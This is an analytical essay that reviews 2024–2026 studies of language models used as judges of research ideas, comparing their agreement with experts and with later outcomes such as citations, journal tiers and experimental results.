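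In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write grant proposals. Two researchers compared proposals with reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from real funded projects. SciJudge, a model trained to predict citations, judged which proposal in each pair would have more impact, and GPT-5.1 judged which was more original.

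Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had models solve scientific problems by finding analogies in other fields. Their novelty judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads ten related papers before it gives a score from 1 to 10. They tested it on 98 ideas about language processing that experts had already rated for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*

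| Study | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Correlation, average of six qualities | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Artiles and colleagues | Agreement on the better report | 68% | 58% |
| Kargupta and colleagues | Agreement on impact | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Kargupta and colleagues | Agreement on originality | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Average difference in novelty score | 1.70 points | 1.73 points |

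### One expert or the average of three

Liu and colleagues don't state whether 0.59 is Astra's correlation with single experts or with the average of all three. An average is easier to predict. With experts correlating at 0.57, the square-root rule and the formula for a panel average give these benchmarks:

| Astra's 0.59 is a correlation with | Another expert would reach | A perfect judge would reach |
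|---|---|---|
| Single experts | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| The average of three | 0.67 | 0.89 |

In the first case Astra was as good as one of the experts. In the second it fell somewhat short of a fourth expert. But a correlation of 0.59 over 72 ideas has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.72, so even the second case wouldn't show that Astra was worse than an expert. (Averaging six qualities narrows the interval a little.)

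The main finding therefore holds in this test. Astra predicted much of what the experts agreed on, unlike the judges that scored near chance on TASTE's filtered proposals.

### An average error of 1.70 points

Shen and colleagues conclude from their figures that Claude, as the judge, disagrees with individual experts no more than the experts disagree with each other. As explained earlier, a judge that gives every item the same rating can also meet that standard, and here it would probably have done better than Claude.

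Two experts put an idea on the same side of the cut-off for "novel" only 57.1% of the time. If the cut-off is near the middle of their scores and the scores are normally distributed, the experts' scores correlate at about 0.22. The constant judge's average error would then be 1.73 / √(2 × (1 − 0.22)), or about 1.4 points, compared with 1.70 for Claude. Claude's error would be smaller than the constant judge's only if the experts' scores correlated above 0.48, so the 1.70 figure is no evidence that Claude can recognise novelty.

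The study's correlations are better evidence. Claude's scores correlated at 0.39 with the experts' average. Most of the ideas had at least two reviews. If each had exactly two, and two experts' scores correlated at 0.22, the expected correlation with the experts' average would be 0.28 for another expert and 0.60 for a perfect judge. So Claude may have done better than another expert would, but the 95% interval for its correlation, about 0.20 to 0.54, includes 0.28.

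Some of that correlation could come from Claude recognising machine-written text. Half of the ideas were machine-written, and experts gave these an average novelty score of 5.62, against 4.86 for the human ideas, according to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary of the original study. A judge that gave every machine-written idea one score and every human idea a lower one would correlate at about 0.28 with the experts' average scores. Calculating Claude's correlation separately for the 49 human and 49 machine-written ideas would remove this effect.

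*When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* also describes an older, less favourable test on that study's ideas. The best of five models was 53.3% consistent with the experts, while the experts were 56.1% consistent with each other. Shen and colleagues used a newer model and gave it related papers, and either change could have improved the result.

### Ten pairs of reports

In Artiles and colleagues' test, the experts' 58% agreement was low enough that it could be due to chance. If all 50 experts had tossed coins, agreement at least that high would occur about 9% of the time.

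The judge's result is stronger than it looks. It matched 34 of the 50 votes and the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Together with the 58%, those numbers fit only two patterns of votes:

- One pair of reports split the voters 5–0, six split them 4–1 and three split them 3–2.
- Three pairs split the voters 5–0 and seven split them 3–2.

A judge that sided with the majority every time would have matched 76% of the votes under the first pattern and 72% under the second. GPT-5.5's 68% is therefore close to the highest possible score on these votes. A judge that chose reports at random would match at least 34 votes about 3% of the time under either pattern.

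There is fair evidence that GPT-5.5 detects something the experts value in a report, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a typical expert. The 95% interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%, and it comes from resampling only ten pairs.

The design also avoids two common problems. The same pipeline, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the reports, so they probably differed little in format. The judge was another company's model, so it wasn't scoring its own writing.

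Kargupta and colleagues' estimate of human agreement is even less certain, because it rests on 15 pairs. The two researchers agreed on which proposal was more original in 13 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 96%. GPT-5.1's 72.4% is inside that interval, so the judge may or may not be worse than a second researcher. The kappas reported for the two researchers imply that their agreement counts ties as a third verdict, while the judges' figures leave ties out. Agreement is harder to reach with three possible verdicts than with two, so the judges' shortfall is a little more serious than it appears.

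Some of the study's counts are also inconsistent. It reports GPT-5.1's agreement as 43 of 60 verdicts, or 72.4%, but 43 of 60 is 71.7%, and 72.4% would fit 42 of 58. If the researchers judged 33 pairs between them, 15 of those twice, they would have produced 48 verdicts, not 60. Each researcher may have judged 33 pairs instead. These errors barely change the percentages, but they leave it unclear how many different proposals the test covered.

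### Easy comparisons

Kargupta and colleagues' sample included proposals from their trained model, GPT-4.1 and an untrained Qwen3-8B. The proposals from GPT-4.1 and Qwen usually lost to the references. On the full test set, SciJudge chose Qwen's proposal over the reference 0.5% of the time, GPT-4.1's 3.9% and the trained model's 29.9%.

If the sample contained equal numbers from each model and resembled the full test set, then SciJudge chose the reference in about 89% of the pairs. It disagreed with the researchers on 23%, so the researchers must have chosen the reference in at least 65%. A judge that always chose the reference, without reading anything, would therefore have agreed with the researchers at least 65% of the time.

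High agreement on the easy pairs can also hide low agreement on the pairs that matter. An average of 76.7% could mean that SciJudge matched the researchers on 90% of the pairs with GPT-4.1 and Qwen but only 50% of the pairs with the trained model. Without agreement figures for each model, the average doesn't show that SciJudge can assess the trained model's proposals, which is what the study used it for.

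Shen and colleagues made a second test easier by using the judge's own scores to choose the pairs. To check how well Claude assessed analogies, they took one analogy from the top quarter of its scores and one from the bottom quarter. Four biomedical AI researchers then chose between them:

| Quality | Researchers' choices that matched Claude's | Kappa between researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two fields | 88.6% | 0.45 |
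| Novelty of the analogy | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Structural depth | 60.0% | −0.13 |

If the scores are normally distributed, 75.7% agreement on such contrasting pairs corresponds to about 62% on random pairs. The result is weakest for structural depth, which the paper describes as how insightful an analogy's mapping is. The researchers agreed with each other less than chance would predict, so their choices can't show whether Claude recognised insight.

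Liu and colleagues chose their 72 ideas without regard to the judge's scores, but the ideas still differed in topic and source. Recognising such differences can raise a judge's overall correlation, as in Landesberg's experiment. Suppose Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.40 among ideas from the same system on comparable topics, and Astra agreed completely with the experts about the differences between systems and topics. If those differences made up about a third of the variation in scores, the overall correlation would be 0.59.

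The same differences would raise the experts' correlation with each other, so Astra could still be as good as an expert. But choosing between ideas on one topic would be harder than the 0.59 implies. A correlation calculated separately for the six ideas on each topic would be more relevant.

### Format and detail

The systems in the *InsightPro* test also wrote in different formats. InsightPro produces short cards, while one rival writes whole papers. Liu and colleagues removed the systems' names and internal links but didn't rewrite the ideas into a common format. Each card includes a comparison with earlier work and an assessment of the idea's potential, which could influence both experts and judges.

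Another of the paper's experiments shows how much presentation can matter. An agent expanded each card into a detailed research plan but kept the core idea fixed. For InsightPro's multi-agent version, with both judges' scores averaged, the effects were:

| Quality | Card | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (1–5) | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Soundness (1–5) | 3.79 | 4.08 |
| Literature novelty (0–100) | 58.6 | 61.3 |

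Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness scores mostly reflect how detailed a description is. They suggest that literature novelty rose because a fuller description makes differences from earlier work easier to see. This is reasonable, since a vague card may hide a real difference. But the extra detail added 2.7 points, more than InsightPro's 1.7-point lead over its best rival when Astra generated the ideas, so that lead could depend on how much detail each system includes.

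The agent could look up more papers while writing the plan, so the test didn't isolate the effect of length. The experts didn't score the detailed plans, and they might have given them higher scores too.

### Judges the authors relied on

All four groups used their judges to argue that their own systems work. Liu and colleagues report that their system beats nine others on novelty, as judged by Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they didn't check Opus against the experts. They also don't give the experts' average score for each system, which would show whether the experts preferred InsightPro's ideas too. The evidence for Astra as a judge is therefore better than the evidence for the database.

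Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about quality comes from model judges. They also disclose that two of them co-founded the research-tools company that funded the work. Their expert test covered finished reports, but they also ran a tournament in which GPT-5.5 chose between unexecuted ideas. The tournament prompt favoured ideas that the research community is unlikely to propose, and their system selects for the same quality.

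After the weaker half of each method's ideas was removed, the paper's system won 72.2% of its comparisons in the tournament judged by GPT-5.5, random combinations won 41.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 won 27.8%. Ten human raters instead gave the system's and Claude's ideas the same average score, 4.03 out of 5, and random combinations 3.75. They rated overall quality on only ten ideas per method, so their scores don't prove the tournament results wrong. But GPT-5.5's agreement with experts about reports is no reason to trust its verdicts in the tournament.

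In Kargupta and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 both wrote the reference proposals and judged originality. Self-preference would make GPT-5.1 favour the references, so that bias can't explain the trained model's wins. More worryingly, rewarding the trained model's intermediate steps as well as its final proposal raised its originality win rate from 56.3% to 61.6%, but the example proposal from that version contains statistics that nobody could verify.

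Authors sometimes publish unfavourable checks of their model judges. *SCI-IDEA* describes another system for generating ideas and reports that GPT-4.1 scored its output 3 to 4 points higher than 15 experts did on a ten-point scale. The correlation between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts' was between 0.02 and 0.17. But after a failed check, authors can also switch to another judge or leave the check out, so the published checks probably make judges look better than they are.

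Shen and colleagues also tested their main claim without a model judge, by showing four biomedical AI researchers 50 pairs of solutions. In each pair, one solution was found by analogy and the other by simply asking a model to search other fields. The researchers considered the analogy-based solution more novel 78% of the time. But they found it reasonable only 67% of the time, compared with 86% for the other solution, a difference that couldn't have been seen from the novelty judge's scores alone.

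## Later outcomes as the test of judgement

Experts often disagree about an idea, and when they agree they can all be wrong. Instead of asking for their opinions, researchers can check whether a judge predicts what later happened to the idea. Every such outcome also depends on things other than the idea's quality:

| Outcome | What it records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal tier | Which kind of journal published the paper | Topic, writing, reputation, results |
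| Citations | How often later papers refer to it | Fashion, the size of the field, the authors' fame |
| Full-paper review | What reviewers thought of the finished work | Writing, and how the results turned out |
| Experimental result | Which idea performed better | The choice of test and the skill of whoever ran it |

Labels that come from editors, reviewers or citing authors still depend on opinion, and only experiments come close to removing it. The novelty labels that Sternlicht and colleagues used also came from full-paper reviews. Outcomes exist only for ideas that somebody pursued, so no outcome will show that a judge was wrong to reject a strange but excellent idea that nobody has tried.

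### Journal tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict where a paper had appeared. Their study, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, was first titled *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*. For the main test, they sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and took 30 recent papers from each tier. They reduced each paper to a pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

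| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on 4,479 other pitches | 59.2% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 11 leading models | 38.8% |
| Average of the 11 leading models | 31.1% |

The editors' figure leaves out 31 of the 120 pitches because the editors' votes on them tied. Each pitch had only about three votes, and individual editors were right 36.2% of the time. The trained model's lead is still too large to be due to chance.

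But requiring the exact tier is a harsh test for a judge that misplaces the boundaries between tiers. Suppose a judge sees one paper from each of the four tiers and places each one tier too high, except the best, which is already in the top tier. It gets one out of four right, the same as guessing, although it never puts a worse paper above a better one. The 11 models made this kind of mistake. Six never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the papers in a single tier.

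The models did much better when they only had to choose the better of two pitches. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at naming the tier from about chance to 55.0%, but its accuracy at choosing between two pitches rose only from 76.0% to 84.3%. Much of what it learned was therefore where the boundaries between tiers lie. The editors may also have had difficulty with the boundaries, since they agreed far more on the order of the pitches than on the exact tiers, but they didn't take the pairwise test.

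The trained models may have succeeded by learning surface cues, such as the topics and theories that top journals favour. Gong and colleagues argue that they didn't, because the untrained models would have used the same cues, but training is how a model would learn which cues matter. When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. This suggests that the smaller model, at least, had relied heavily on the fuller description.

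The skill also transferred poorly. GPT-4.1 trained on management papers averaged 37.9% accuracy in seven other social sciences. With training in each field, the best results ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The psychology result seems too high to come from judging quality alone. Editors decide partly on methods and results, which the pitches leave out, so psychology journals in different tiers probably publish recognisably different kinds of work. Testing the model on papers about the same topic from journals in different tiers would show how much its accuracy depends on those differences.

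### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They paired papers from the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other, and trained a model, SciJudge, to pick the more cited one. From titles and abstracts, the most accurate version picked correctly 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. Kargupta and colleagues later used SciJudge to judge the impact of grant proposals.

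GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without any such training. That test used papers published through 2024, so GPT-5.4 may have memorized which ones became famous.

Matching papers by field and year removes the most obvious distortions, but fashionable topics within a field still attract more citations. In one published example, SciJudge correctly chose a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on producing training data. The reasoning it generated included "citation momentum" and the claim that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it would favour a dull paper on optimisation as much as an insightful one.

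### Reviews of the finished paper

Reviewers can also judge whether a paper's methods were sound, a narrower question than whether the work is important. SoundnessBench, Ho and colleagues' test of research proposals, takes its labels from such reviews, using only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed. In one weak proposal, the hypothesis was that a different mathematical function inside a neural network would make it better at generating images. The plan was to test this on a single dataset of handwritten digits and compare the pictures by eye.

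The reviewers had seen the results, which a judge reading only the proposal has not. A model might therefore miss a weak proposal because the weakness wasn't visible yet. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text as the models, with one researcher per proposal. The published percentages imply how often these researchers matched the full-paper reviews:

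| Judge | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers reading only the proposal | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.4% | 56.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 65.3% | 83.5% |

The researchers matched the label on 260 of the 327 proposals (kappa 0.53), so the proposals contain enough information to catch most weak methods. GPT-5.4 approved about as many of the sound proposals as the researchers did but more than three times as many of the weak ones, so it was worse at telling the two apart, not just more lenient.

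GPT-5.4 notices blatant flaws but can miss subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

A sound plan can still produce a disappointing project. Reviewers in the 2024 study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* rated machine-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but they seem to have paid little attention to practical difficulties. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility.

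Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher chose some topics, received a random idea from one of them, and spent about 100 hours on experiments and a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10, before and after the work:

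| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four qualities. The AI ideas scored clearly higher before the work and slightly lower afterwards, though with 43 projects the final difference could be chance. For most qualities, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

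Reviewers of the original descriptions often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small improvements. The researchers who carried out the ideas changed experimental details but not the proposed methods. For six AI ideas, they dropped a planned study with human raters that had been part of the ideas' appeal, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusion.

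The drop in novelty scores matters most for anyone using a model to judge novelty. The methods hadn't changed, so carrying them out can't have made them much less novel. Either the descriptions had made the AI ideas sound newer than they were, or poor results made reviewers less generous about novelty too. Either way, the scores measured something besides novelty. A model trained on people's first impressions, like Bao and colleagues' reward model, could learn to overrate the same kinds of idea.

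In the 2024 study, ideas that came from finished work were also much easier to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper over a rejected one 71.4% of the time, even when both had been rewritten as proposals. The same method was right only 53.3% of the time on the study's new ideas. A proposal based on a finished paper can include what its authors learned while doing the work, as the reference questions in RQ-Bench did. Claude may also have remembered some of the papers, which were already public.

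### Predicting which method works

Si and colleagues' second set of scores is still opinion, though better informed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used measured results instead. Each item describes a goal and two methods tested in the same paper, and the judge predicts which method did better on more benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs, with access to earlier papers, was right on 77.0% of 1,585 new pairs. Without the training, it was right on 51.9%.

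Wen and colleagues are too pessimistic in describing the untrained models as no better than random guessing. They showed the models each pair of methods in both orders and counted a verdict as wrong if the choice changed. Under this rule, a judge that tossed a new coin each time would score 25%, not 50%. If GPT-4.1 had been inconsistent on a fifth of the pairs, for example, its score of 51.9% would mean it was right on 65% of the rest.

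People found the task hard as well. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. That is 22 pairs against 29, so the system's lead could be due to chance. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each one matched the majority 75.1% of the time, and five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

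Authors usually report that their new method beats the older ones, so a judge could take a shortcut on published results by working out which method the paper was promoting. However, the trained system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing method didn't mislead it either, though it slightly favoured longer descriptions. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' study, where this shortcut wasn't available, but there were only 35 ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on the same kind of task, with pairs taken from public leaderboards.

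An experiment can settle whether an idea works but not whether it is insightful. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Their failure taught physicists more than most successes do. Conversely, a small adjustment to a program's settings can give it the best score on every benchmark without teaching anyone anything. A reviewer in Si and colleagues' study complained that "the experiments should not just be numbers" and wanted to know why the method had produced them.

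### Designing experiments

TasteVal tests whether a model can make progress by choosing experiments, rather than whether it can judge an idea from a description. Sherburn and co-author Oliver Jaffe gave 20 models eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate model writes and runs the code, and the first model uses the result to plan the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The main measure is how much computing time a good choice of experiments saves:

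compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

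This is consistent with the near-chance scores on TASTE, where models had to predict which research proposals people preferred. In TasteVal a model sees the result of every experiment and can abandon a bad idea, while a model judging proposals gets no feedback. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise a question worth asking.

It also supplies a score to aim for. When Sherburn and Jaffe hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus was compared with had seen the scores. But the version with hidden scoring is more relevant, because someone looking for insight has no score to consult.

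One part of the study comes closer to judging ideas. Models predicted the score of each of 1,173 experiments from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation would allow.

High scores on TasteVal didn't require new ideas. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, and many of the more successful ones combined or modified published techniques. None of them, and none of the experts' submissions, had a major component missing from the literature.
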